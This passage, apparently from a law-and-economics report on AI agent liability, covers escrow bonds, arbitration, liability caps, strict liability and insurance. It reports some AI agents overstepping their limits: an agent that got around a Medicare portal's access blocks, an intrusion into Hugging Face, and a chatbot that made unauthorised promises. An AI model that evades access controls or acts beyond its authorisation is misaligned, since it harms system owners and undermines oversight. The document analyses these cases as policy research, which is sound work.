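The test used simulated database failures, with harm measured in artificial units. Without any protection, the agent's mistakes did 6,796 units of harm. Repair alone reduced this to 5,000, and Recourse left 2,470. Over ten versions of the test, Recourse left 49.8% (±12.6 points) less uncompensated harm than systems with only permission checks and local repair.

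Payouts account for 1,198 units of the improvement from 5,000 to 2,470, which is less than half. The other 1,332 units are harm that Recourse prevented by blocking some of the actions. Most of the remaining 2,470 was presumably above the payout limits, so the bond does not cover it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues report that an ordinary escrow company with the same payout rules got exactly the same result. They argue that the blockchain is useful when the parties do not trust any one company to hold the money and pay it out. Otherwise, the parties can use the simpler system.

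Recourse, like any shared deposit, can run out when many agents fail at once. In the tests, the $10,000 bond paid in full for up to eight simultaneous failures but ran out at sixteen. Agents that run on the same model can easily fail together, for example after a bad update. But a large bond sits idle most of the time. In the tests, the share in use fell from 67% to 3% as the bond grew.

The system also needs people to check claims, because customers can exaggerate. Anyone can dispute a claim by putting down a deposit. The disputer wins the claimant's deposit if the claim is false and loses its own if the claim is sound. With deposits of $100 each and an inspection cost of $20, disputing is profitable only if the disputer thinks the claim is more than 60% likely to be false. With deposits of $20, it is never profitable. Someone who inspected first and disputed only false claims would do better,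 but would still need to find enough of them to pay for the inspections. In the tests, losses rose to about five times the normal level when claimants exaggerated and nobody disputed their claims.

Small claims may also cost too much to settle. Blockchain fees for one claim were less than a cent at the price the team measured on a test network, but would be $278, or 28% of the $1,000 limit, at the price it assumed for a busy one.

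### Harms that money cannot undo

Bindschaedler and colleagues don't rely on bonds of any size for some harms, such as leaked data, irreversible transfers, physical effects and damage to reputation. They think actions that risk these harms need strict approval beforehand, because nobody can repair the harm or reliably limit it in advance.

Recourse excludes transfers because there is nothing to repair, while the Agentic Risk Standard covers losses of this kind. Money can make up for lost money, and someone who loses $150,000 from a crypto wallet and gets $150,000 back is more or less where he started. Both designs are reasonable for their purposes.

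The leak in case C is a harder problem because the firm's $20,000 might pay for legal advice and for telling its customers, but it cannot make the stranger forget the records. A customer can change a leaked card number but not a leaked medical history. Hua and colleagues list invasion of privacy, defamation, biased answers and psychological harm among the failures that have no agreed price. An escrow contract can still set a payment for them, but the amount is a poor measure of what the victim lost.

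A bond could still help prevent these harms, because the fear of losing money can deter a provider whether or not money repairs the damage. The formula S > c ÷ (q × d), which gave $6.7 million, does not include the size of the harm, so nobody has to put an exact price on a medical history. But someone has to decide which precautions the provider should take, and neither the provider nor its customer has a strong reason to choose the ones that protect other people.

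The formula also shows why bonds work poorly against rare disasters. Suppose a $1 million precaution would halve a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The provider would need $2 billion at stake for the precaution to be worth buying, even if a breach were certain to be detected.

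## Disputes that automatic settlement cannot decide

A smart contract can hold the $20,000 bond for the database job, but it pays the firm only after someone reports a breach. The parties may disagree about what a term means, whether the report is true, or whether the deal should bind them at all. These disagreements are a problem for Premise 5, which is that such disputes are settled automatically, without a court.

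### What a court can do

| Power of a court | How the firm or the provider might need it | What the escrow program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret unclear words | To settle whether merging John Smith with J. Smith was "sensible" | Apply a coded test, if there is one |
| Fill gaps | To settle who pays if the firm's old server fails halfway and the contract does not cover this | Nothing, without an instruction for that event |
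| Hear evidence from outside the record | To hear an employee deny telling the agent to email the file | Use only the data it receives |
| Void a bargain for fraud, mistake or coercion | To release the provider if the firm lied about the state of its records | Treat every signed agreement as valid |
| Order someone to stop | To forbid the stranger to publish the customers' details | Move the money it holds |
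| Compel disclosure | To obtain the provider's internal messages about a known fault | Pay the firm if the provider sends no log |
| Reach other assets | To collect $300,000 from a provider that posted $20,000 | Pay out $20,000 |

Courts use these powers cautiously and may refuse an order. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser Comet includes an agent that shops on Amazon through the customer's own account. Amazon wanted the agent off its site, which no deposit could achieve. In March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but the order never took effect, and an appeal court cancelled it on August 4.

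The appeal depended on who was visiting Amazon's computers. According to the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the judges concluded that it was the customer, because Comet exchanged screenshots and instructions with Perplexity but only the customer's browser communicated with Amazon. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard* (2026) adds that Amazon can still pursue claims for breach of contract and other wrongs.

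### Trades at 250 times the market price

Automatic settlement led to a major lawsuit before language-model agents existed. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange that also placed most of the standing orders on its own market.

1. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its orders. The program stopped placing new ones, and the old ones gradually ran out.
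2. On April 19, the exchange's software calculated that two traders who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
3. B2C2, a trading firm, ran software that based its prices on other people's orders. There were now too few, so the software fell back on a price its programmer had set earlier, 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04.
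4. The two programs made 13 trades, and the exchange settled them at once. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12.
5. The next day, Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued.

Every program had run as coded. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible", but in a risk notice on its website Quoine reserved the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The trial judge held that the notice was not part of the contract. He also refused to read in an unwritten right to cancel, because it would contradict the written term.

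Quoine's other main argument relied on the law of mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But no human on either side knew about these trades until they were over, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

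The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind. They asked whether, when he wrote the software, he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The court would also consider anything he learned between writing the code and the trades. According to the evidence, he had tried a very high fallback price, then cut it to 50 bitcoin and later to 10. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect his firm if the market emptied, and he thought a sale at that price was unlikely. The judges held, by four to one, that the trades stood and that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

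The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, wrote that computers should serve people, and he thought it wrong to ignore a mistake that anyone looking at the trades would have seen. B2C2's staff had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown. Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since no third party had yet relied on them.

The result matches what the software did, but the judges reached it by questioning a programmer about his motives, which no ledger records, and a slightly different history could have reversed it. The trial judge also refused to make Quoine return the bitcoin, because its price had risen so far that returning it would cause Quoine substantial hardship. B2C2 would get damages instead, a remedy that depends on someone noticing the hardship.

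The programmer test will be hard to apply to AI agents. The court limited it to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. EigenAI, the re-execution service, makes a language model deterministic in that sense by fixing the seed and the hardware. But nobody at the developer chose the model's answer in advance as B2C2's programmer did in choosing 10 bitcoin, so what the programmer had in mind may reveal nothing about a particular bad deal.

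### Promises made by a chatbot

In June 2025, a man named Liang asked a Chinese AI application about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it promised him ¥100,000 if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for nearly ¥10,000, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI has no legal personality and so cannot make a binding promise by itself, and that the developer had not authorised it to make promises for the company. Neither side appealed, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

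Air Canada's chatbot told a Canadian customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, but the airline then refused his claim. As *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts, a tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and awarded him damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its information was accurate.

The cases are compatible, because Liang relied on a promise that nobody had authorised, while the Canadian relied on an airline's description of its own fares. But a program that searched the two transcripts for a clear statement in the customer's favour would have paid both men, because the transcripts did not show the difference between the cases, which was the company's relationship to what its chatbot said.

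Neither case decided when a purchase by an AI agent binds its user. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, endorses agency-law scholar Deborah DeMott's view that such software is not a legal agent, only "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". On this view, the software's independence does not change who is responsible for it. A legal commentary on Mondaq lists what someone would still have to establish: which terms applied, who presented them, what counted as acceptance, when the contract formed, and whether the agent stayed within what its user had delegated.

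Existing law may also bind people unexpectedly. Under the principle of ratification, a company that knowingly accepts an unauthorised deal can become bound by it. Forkast reports a warning from the American Arbitration Association that this could commit companies to what their agents did. The association sells dispute resolution, so it has an interest in the subject, but the concern seems reasonable when an agent can make hundreds of purchases before anyone reviews them.

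### Fooling a program

Automation can also weaken a legal claim. Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, sued over tax refunds it said it had paid on false applications. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* explains that its claim for deceit failed in England because the system paid whenever someone submitted a completed form, so the applications had not led any official or the software to believe anything. Dechert adds that a claimant can sometimes prove reliance through an automated system, but has to show more than that someone exploited it.

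Suppose the escrow program for the database job releases the $2,000 when the new database has the right number of rows, and the provider fills those rows with junk. If nobody at the firm read or relied on a false statement, the firm might struggle to prove fraud. It could still sue for breach of contract if the contract required more than a row count. Firms that use a program to release payment should therefore state in the contract that passing the test does not prove the work was good.

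### Someone has to report the facts

A smart contract can read its own ledger but cannot inspect a database or a hotel room, so somebody has to report what happened, and whoever reports it in effect decides the case. In verifiable agent insurance, a verifier does this, and Hua and colleagues assume that it is honest. They suggest that a provider could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the log was checked correctly without revealing its contents. This would remove the need to trust the verifier, but a correct check of a false log would still produce a valid proof.

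Using several reporters helps only if lying costs them something. Suppose five reporters each stake $1,000 and the majority decides. If a later appeal can expose liars and take their stakes, buying three votes should cost a little over $3,000. This is enough to protect the $2,000 fee but not the $20,000 bond. Without an appeal, nobody establishes that the reporters lied, so their stakes don't deter them.

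Even honest reporters can disagree about what a rule means. Hua and colleagues traced 7 of their 22 false alarms to ambiguous wording in the policies. More logging would not settle those cases, because a customer could have meant either the strict or the loose reading of the rule.

GenLayer has AI models interpret the disputed terms and vote. This is fast, and perhaps good enough for many small disputes. But the AI models that labelled the Carnegie Mellon test runs sometimes disagreed with human checkers.

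### Why automatic refunds are still worth having

Courts serve small customers badly. The appeal judgment in the Quoine case came nearly three years after the trades, and the court had still not set the damages. GenLayer puts the minimum cost of a case at $100,000, which is too high because there are small-claims tribunals like the one in the Air Canada case. But suing a provider in another country over $2,000 would rarely be sensible. A firm with a 70% chance of winning would expect to recover at most $1,400, and a few days of staff time could cost that much.

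For a job of this size, an automatic refund may be the only remedy anyone would use. It doesn't have to be very accurate to be better than a right that nobody exercises. Escrow also helps the firm because the provider has to prove delivery or go to court to get the money, whereas a firm that has already paid must pursue the provider for a refund.

### Windows, appeals and arbitrators

Most serious designs let a person intervene. Under Hua and colleagues' Agentic Risk Standard, both sides sign an agreement that sets how long the customer has to file a claim or dispute a result. An arbiter can decide disputes, and the agreement may let the human customer override the normal steps in defined circumstances.

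Waiting costs little when only the payment is delayed. At a cost of 10% a year, holding the $2,000 fee for 14 days costs the provider about $8. A period for cancelling the deal itself can also have legal value. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a widely adopted American law. The Act lets an individual undo a transaction if he made an error while dealing with a company's automated system and the system gave him no chance to correct it. He must act promptly and return what he received. The wording covers the individual's own error, so it may not help someone whose agent made the error.

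If the two sides still disagree, they can go to an arbitrator, a private judge they agreed on beforehand. Under a 1958 treaty, the New York Convention, courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitral awards without rehearing the dispute. They can refuse on narrow grounds, for example if one side had no chance to present its case. Courts can therefore take money from a provider's bank account to enforce an award, whereas a smart contract can pay out only the deposit.

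Courts also check how the arbitrator reached the decision. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes a Quebec ruling from April 2026 that set aside an award because an AI tool had invented every legal citation in it. The court allowed arbitrators to use AI for help but not to let it decide the case.

It is unclear whether the law would treat a decision made entirely by AI as an arbitration award, even if both sides had agreed to let AI decide. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the law professor Amy Schmitz notes that the 1925 US arbitration statute basically tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, though nobody had AI arbitrators in mind at the time. Until courts settle this, a customer who wins before an AI judge can count on collecting little beyond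 the money in escrow.

Arbitration also requires an agreement made before the dispute. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents governed by one organisation, agents from several organisations that have agreed on shared rules, and agents that meet on open networks with no central authority. Shared rules can name an arbitrator for everyone who joins. On an open network, each pair of agents would have to agree on one, and even then a provider known only by a wallet address can ignore the award.

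### Which disputes to automate

Let V be the amount in dispute, H the cost of a hearing, and e₁ and e₂ the shares of disputes that the program and the arbitrator get wrong. If a wrong decision costs the losing side V, a hearing is worth its cost when

*(e₁ − e₂) × V > H.*

Suppose the program gets 10% of disputes wrong, the arbitrator gets 2% wrong, and a hearing costs $1,500. Using the arbitrator then avoids an average loss of 8% of the amount in dispute, so a hearing is worth its cost only when that amount is above $18,750. On these invented figures, the program should decide who gets the $2,000 fee, and the $20,000 bond is barely large enough to justify an arbitrator.

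The program's error rate depends on how clear the claim is. In case A, nothing arrived and the program is almost never wrong, so even a large refund can be automatic. In case B, if the provider blames the firm's old records, the program may do little better than guessing, so a hearing could be worthwhile for much less than $18,750, particularly if an expert can check a sample of records in an hour.

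The formula also assumes that a mistake causes only a financial loss that someone could repay, so it doesn't apply to irreversible actions, which need approval beforehand.

In case C, the log may show that the email went out, and a program could promptly pay the $20,000 unless the provider claims that an employee ordered the email sent. An arbitrator could hear that claim. But the firm most urgently needs to stop the stranger from using the records, and it has to go to court for that because the stranger never agreed to arbitrate.

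## How private commitments depend on liability law

Contracts, bonds and arbitration protect the firm that ordered the database, but not the people whose details reached a stranger in case C. Premise 6 is that private assurance covers everyone harmed, including people who signed nothing. That is hard to achieve by contract, because a contract generally creates rights and duties only for its parties. Two companies can include a promise to an outsider, who may then be able to enforce it, but they seldom have much reason to.

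The same rule also protects outsiders. If the provider's contract with the firm limits its liability to $2,000, that limit binds only the two of them, so it does not reduce what a person in the database can claim. That person also has not agreed to arbitrate or given up the right to join a class action. But without a contract, the person's claim has to rest on tort law or a statute.

### What the caps cover

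The standard terms of the big AI developers cap liability at a year of fees. The customer's remaining protection depends on the exceptions to the cap, which differ between OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

| | OpenAI (May 2025) | Anthropic (current terms) |
|---|---|---|
| Most that either side owes | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
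| What escapes the cap | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct; indemnities; the customer's bills | Indemnities |
| Outsiders' claims that the developer pays for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Outsiders' claims that the customer pays for | Claims over the customer's own applications, its content, or use that breaks the agreement | Claims over the customer's inputs, or use that breaks the usage rules |

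OpenAI's terms also rule out indirect damages such as lost profits, unless OpenAI breaches its security or confidentiality promises. The cap still applies to such a breach. Suppose a customer paid $100,000 over the past year, and a breach of the security promises costs it $3 million, mostly in lost business. The customer may include the lost business in its claim but collects at most $100,000, unless it can prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) lists the same three exceptions in the version dated January 1, 2026.

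Anthropic's liability cap applies whether the customer sues for breach of contract, negligence or strict product liability, and the terms exclude compensation for lost data. Courts can override some of these limits. Anthropic's American contracts come under California law, and in 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but few customers whose agent has made a mistake will be able to prove that the injury was wilful.

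An indemnity is a promise to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other party. Suppose a start-up builds its database agent on OpenAI's model, the agent leaks the table, and the people listed in it sue OpenAI. Because the agent is the start-up's own application, the start-up has promised to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, and the cap does not limit this promise. The outsiders can still collect from OpenAI, but if the start-up has the money, it bears the loss, even if the leak was caused by a weakness in the model that only OpenAI could have fixed.

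### Following one leak

Suppose the leaked table holds the names and medical records of 5,000 Californians. California's privacy statute lets people claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving a loss, if a business covered by the law exposed certain kinds of sensitive data through inadequate security. If the firm is large enough for the law to apply, it could owe at least $500,000. It could recover the $20,000 bond and perhaps another $2,000 under the cap from the provider, leaving it about $478,000 short.

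The 5,000 people could also sue the provider, but they would have to persuade a court that it owed them a duty of care. American courts are often reluctant to find such a duty when the loss is purely financial and the two sides never dealt with each other. Victims have broader rights under European data protection law. They can claim compensation, including for distress, from the company that decides how to use the data and from any company that mishandles the data on its behalf. Either company may have to pay the whole amount.

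A leaked medical history has no market price, a problem that bonds leave unsolved and the California statute addresses by setting a price.

### Victims with no contract at all

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems while working for OpenAI itself. The July attack on Hugging Face arose from an internal security test. On June 18, another agent was researching public medical spending when the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information, and the agent got around the blocks. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records. No customer had ordered either job, so there was no fee to refund or bond to claim.

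Hugging Face probably has the better claim of the two. California's anti-hacking statute lets the owner of a computer sue for damages, including the cost of checking what an intruder changed. But Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight. He asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing instead. Small companies are unlikely to sue if a well-known one is unwilling to.

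Australia could not have sued before September, because it did not know about the breach. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11 and reported it on September 10, 84 days after it happened, by writing to a public mailbox for vulnerability reports. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, warned of legal consequences. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", so compensation would probably be small and give OpenAI little reason to change.

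Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit that no agent had attacked, filed the first lawsuit on September 29, suing OpenAI in San Francisco. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, and does not seek damages. LASST argues that OpenAI broke the anti-hacking statute, and is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

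LASST first has to show that the hack harmed it. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST says it had to divert staff and money from its normal work to educating regulators and the public. A 2023 ruling strengthens this argument, because California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna on similar grounds.

The harder question is probably whether OpenAI acted knowingly. The statute forbids *knowingly* entering a computer without permission, and OpenAI could say that none of its employees knew. California's AB 316 prevents a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. It still lets the company present evidence about causation and what it could have foreseen, and it doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. The Singapore judges in the Quoine case looked at what the programmer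 knew, but here no programmer chose the target.

Even if LASST wins, Hugging Face will receive nothing, because the Unfair Competition Law provides for court orders and the return of money, not damages.

### Negligence, strict liability and the problem of proof

In a negligence case, the victim must show that the provider owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. Courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. By that test, the payment provider from the discussion of bonds is careless if it skips the $100,000 safeguards that would cut its yearly chance of a $10 million failure from 2% to 0.5%.

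The victim must also prove that the safeguards would have prevented this particular failure. Let p₀ be the chance of a failure without the precaution and p₁ the chance with it. The share of failures that the precaution would have prevented is

*(p₀ − p₁) ÷ p₀.*

In the example, there is a 75% chance that the missing safeguard would have prevented the failure. The usual standard in a civil case is "more likely than not", so the victim wins. Suppose a different safeguard costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of failure from 2% to 1.2%. It reduces expected harm by $80,000, so the provider ought to buy it. But it would have prevented only 40% of failures, so no single victim can show that the omission probably caused the loss. If courts apply the standard strictly, a provider can skip such safeguards every year and never pay damages for it.

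Strict liability removes this problem because the victim doesn't have to identify a missing precaution. It also makes the provider pay for the harm that remains after reasonable care. For the payment service with its $100,000 safeguards, that harm is $50,000 a year. Under negligence the victims bear that cost, so a careful provider may run more agents than it would if it paid for all the harm its agents do.

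A victim who sues has to show that the AI system caused the damage. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, give the example of an attacker who uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write code to exploit it. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff also note that in cyber insurance, the lawyers insurers hire to run investigations sometimes keep details of a company's safeguards out of the record in case someone sues.

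Hua and colleagues point out that even a customer may have to get the evidence from the provider it is making a claim against. A third party is worse off, because the signed hashes in their scheme go to the user, and a third party would need a court order to get the stored input to have the job re-run.

Proof is sometimes easy, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where a customer had a screenshot of what the airline's chatbot told him and the airline's own website contradicted it. The tribunal in British Columbia found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$650 in damages, although the airline had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal also rejected the airline's argument that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its site, because it saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. However,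 the case does not help a stranger establish a duty of care, because Moffatt was a customer, and an airline clearly owes reasonable care to customers whose questions it answers.

### Whether strict liability could harm the people it protects

Many legal scholars think companies selling AI should be strictly liable because they believe AI systems are too opaque for victims to prove negligence. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that this conclusion leaves out the cost of insurance. Geistfeld is a law professor at New York University who drafts the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, and American courts often follow the institute's work.

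His argument goes like this:

1. Companies facing strict liability buy liability insurance and pass the premiums on in their prices.
2. Many of the injuries that this insurance pays for are already covered by the victims' own policies, such as health insurance.
3. The people whom tort law protects therefore pay twice to insure the same injury.
4. If the extra cost exceeds the value of the improvement in safety, strict liability leaves them worse off than negligence would, even though it makes products safer.

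Suppose strict liability would prevent $20 of injury per customer each year and raise the price of a product by $90. Of the increase, $40 buys compensation that customers didn't already have, and $50 goes to lawyers, administration and injuries that health insurance would have paid for anyway. Each customer pays $90 more and gains $60. Strict liability would have to prevent more than $50 of injury per customer for the gain to exceed the price increase.

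This is a good argument about products that mainly injure their own buyers, especially physically, but it is weaker when strangers are harmed. The people in the leaked database didn't buy the agent. The firm may pass some of the cost on to them, but a bank that refunds fraud victims or a government whose portal an agent enters pays no part of the price. The duplication is also smaller where victims have no insurance of their own, and far fewer people are insured against a leaked medical history than against a broken leg. Health insurers can often reclaim what they paid from the party at fault, which should lower their premiums somewhat, although pursuing the claim costs money.

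Legislators could also apply strict liability to harms that mostly fall on outsiders, where Geistfeld's objection is weakest, and keep negligence for injuries to customers who already have insurance.

### Damages for a catastrophe that nobody could pay for

Having to compensate victims deters a company too little if it is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it would owe, and no company could pay for the largest catastrophes. Weil, the law professor who would require developers to carry insurance, addresses this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes that courts add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, in cases where a smaller harm points to a larger danger.

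Suppose a model carries a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. The same weakness has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 million accident that reaches a court. With ordinary damages, the developer expects to pay $10,000 a year for the small accidents and treats the catastrophe as almost free. If P is the chance of the catastrophe, H the harm, and a the chance of the smaller accident, the punitive award that corrects this is

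*P × H ÷ a = $10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion.*

The developer now expects to pay $10.01 million a year, which equals the expected harm from both. American law normally requires malice or recklessness for such an award, but Weil would not.

American constitutional law is a serious obstacle to Weil's proposal. In 2003, the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, so the award in this example would usually have to be below $10 million. In 2007 it added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. An older case gives the proposal some support, because the Court took account of the harm that the defendant's scheme could have done if it had succeeded. But allowing a ratio of a thousand to one would require a large change in the law.

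Weil's proposal works only for developers that are rich or insured, because a company that cannot pay for the catastrophe may not be able to pay $1 billion either. California does not allow insurance against punitive damages. The award also depends on a guess about the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is one in a million, the award should be $100 million rather than $1 billion. A regulator deciding which precautions to require has to make much the same guess, but a jury is probably not the best body to make it. The developer also pays nothing if no small accident happens before the catastrophe.

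Public fines do not make up for this in California. Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI models, caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU has gone furthest in giving victims rights to compensation that no contract can remove or cap. Its Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage, but need not show carelessness. A company that supplies a model inside someone else's product can be liable as the maker of a component.

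The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. Verifiable agent insurance has a similar rule: a provider that does not produce its log loses the dispute. But the directive's rule protects people who never dealt with the company. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

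Only individuals can claim under the directive, though, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data not used for professional purposes. Privacy violations and purely financial losses are not enough on their own. In the database example, neither the firm nor the people whose details leaked could claim, so those people would have to rely on data protection law. A company can usually defend itself by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, and AI developers will presumably try this often.

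In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's carelessness and what its AI system did, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 for lack of agreement. Outside product liability and data protection, victims therefore depend on each country's ordinary tort law.

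In the United States, the main tests of AI liability so far concern chatbots. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) mentions seven families who sued in November 2025, alleging that developers' chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Earlier that year, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's death. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the point.

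These plaintiffs include parents who never used the service. If courts accept that a chatbot is a product, its makers can owe compensation to people who never agreed to their terms, and the caps will not limit what those people recover.

### Why insurance and bonds follow the law

If the people in the database have no legal claim against the provider, a liability policy with a $10 million limit pays them nothing. (Even when they have a claim, the policy may exclude AI.)

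Let p be the yearly chance that a provider's agents leak data, D the damages a court would award, and w the chance that victims find out, sue and win. The provider's expected liability is

*p × w × D,*

which is also the fair premium for insuring it. Suppose p is 1% and D is $1 million, and the provider could halve the chance of a leak for $3,000 a year.

| Chance that victims find out, sue and win | Fair premium | What the $3,000 safeguard saves |
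|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $500 |
| 80% | $8,000 | $4,000 |

The agents and the harm are the same in both cases, but the provider buys the safeguard only in the second. An insurer could offer a discount for the safeguard of $500 in the first case and $4,000 in the second. The insurer's influence over the provider therefore depends on w, which depends on rules about evidence, duty and cost that insurers do not write.

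In principle, a provider could promise to compensate outsiders even if no law made it liable to them. For example, its smart contract could pay $100 to each person whose record the agent sends to an unlisted address. Covering 5,000 people would require a $500,000 reserve for a $2,000 job. Providers have little reason to offer this while outsiders have no legal claim on anyone, because the paying customers get nothing from it.

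Once a statute lets those 5,000 people claim at least $500,000 from the firm, the firm will ask for a larger bond, insurance or a safer agent. If it thinks one such job in 200 ends in a leak, it expects to lose at least $2,500 per job, which is more than the fee. Both sides can use the amount a court would award to estimate how large the bond should be. The contract then helps protect strangers, because the firm is liable for their losses.

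Negotiations also depend on liability law. Delangue's request for $100 million of computing would be more persuasive if OpenAI expected a court to award about that much. After he said that Hugging Face could not afford a legal fight, OpenAI's main reason to agree was to protect its reputation.

Some private finance proposals rely explicitly on courts. AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined AI disaster happens. One possible trigger is a court award of damages, which AI Frontiers describes as accurate but slow. A faster design would move the money into escrow when a measurable failure occurs and pay it out after a court confirms liability.

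### Whether a policy or a certificate should block lawsuits

Companies that buy insurance or pass a technical check may ask for protection from lawsuits in return. If buying a liability policy barred claims against the buyer, the policy would have nothing to pay for. A workable exchange has to give victims something. In most American states, employers must buy insurance that pays injured workers regardless of fault, and in return the workers usually cannot sue them. AI providers could get a similar deal if legislators decided which victims qualify and how much each injury is worth, though the people an AI agent might harm are much harder to define as a group than workers are. The result would be a public compensation scheme run by private insurers.

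Passing a verification test should protect a provider only on the point tested. A valid proof of inference ought to settle a dispute over which model ran, but not over whether the provider should have stopped the agent from emailing the table.

A broader certificate, such as one from an auditor who tested the agent against planted instructions, is relevant evidence of care. The best argument for rewarding it with legal protection is that providers might otherwise not pay for the audit, but full protection can remove their reason to buy safeguards. Suppose a certificate costs $2,000 and blocks every suit. The provider that expects to pay $8,000 a year in liability will buy it and skip the $3,000 safeguard. If the certificate instead made cases harder to win, cutting w from 80% to 70%, the safeguard would reduce expected liability by $3,500 a year, more than its cost, so the provider would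 still buy it. With the safeguard in place, the certificate would cut expected liability from $4,000 to $3,500, so the provider would pay up to $500 for it.

In product cases, American courts generally treat compliance with safety standards as evidence in the company's favour, not as a complete defence. The EU directive is stricter. It presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, and even a product that meets every rule may still be defective.

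## What insurers cover and what they refuse

Liability law gives an AI company a reason to buy insurance, but it does not require anyone to sell it. Premise 7 is that insurers will price and police the remaining risk. They have to price it first, because an insurer has no leverage over a company it refuses to insure.

### Independent and shared losses

Insurance works best when an insurer has many customers whose losses are unrelated, knows roughly how often losses happen, knows the most it might have to pay, and can see how careful each customer is.

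Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because its AI agent fails. The insurer would pay an average of $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will pay between $4 million and $16 million in about 96 years out of 100, and more than $20 million only once in several hundred years. If instead all the agents run on one model and fail only when that model fails, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

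The insurer needs enough money to get through a bad year, and its investors want a return on that money. The table assumes that they want 10% a year and that premiums supply the first $10 million.

| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Bad year the insurer prepares for | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Money it needs from investors | $10 million | $990 million |
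| Yearly return on that money | $1 million | $99 million |
| Premium per firm, before other costs | $11,000 | $109,000 |

Few firms would pay $109,000 to insure against an expected loss of $10,000.

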